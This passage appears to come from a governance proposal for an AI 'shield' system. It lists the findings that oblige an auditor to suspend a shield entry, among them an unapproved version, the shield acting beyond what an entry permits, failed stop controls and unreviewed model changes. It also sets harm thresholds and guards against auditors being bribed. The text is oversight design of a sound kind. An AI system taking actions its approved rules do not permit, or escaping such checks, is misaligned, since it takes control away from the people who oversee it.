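### Findings that require a suspension

An auditor who only writes reports depends on the operators to act on them. The founders should therefore name the findings that oblige an auditor to suspend an entry:

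- The version running at any center differs from the approved one, or the shield has taken an action under the entry that its text doesn't permit.
- The log has no valid approval for the entry, or one person filled two of the roles of proposer, verifier and approver.
- Evidence that the approvers relied on was false or incomplete, and the correct evidence could have changed the vote.
- The entry has caused more harm than the approvers accepted in writing. For entry 41, they might set the limit at three wrongful disconnections in a year.
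- The stop control or the timer failed a test.
- The operators changed the AI model without comparing it with the old one.
- The operators haven't supplied a record within 72 hours of the auditor's request.
- Two versions of the log disagree about the entry.

The limit of three wrongful disconnections could suspend an acceptable entry by chance. If the true rate is the one a year that the approvers accepted, and mistakes happen independently, there is about a 2% chance of four or more in a year. A limit of one would suspend the same entry in about 26% of years. The approvers should choose the limit before the entry takes effect, when they don't yet know whom a suspension would embarrass.

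While an entry is suspended, the shield should alert a person when the trigger occurs, as it would if the entry had lapsed. If the fault is an altered file, the operators can end the suspension by restoring the approved version and letting the auditor check it. If the fault is in the approval or the evidence, the panel has to vote again.

An attacker could bribe or deceive an auditor into switching off a defense just before an attack. A single auditor should therefore be able to suspend an entry for at most 72 hours, unless a second auditor confirms the finding. Suspending several entries at once should require two auditors from the start, unless the entries are already doing harm.

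Disagreement with the approvers' judgment should not be on the list of grounds for suspending an entry. An auditor who thinks that one wrongful disconnection a year is too many can publish that opinion and require the panel to answer it in writing. If the auditor could suspend the entry for that reason alone, the auditor would in effect be a sixth panel member with a veto, whom none of the affected groups had chosen for that role.
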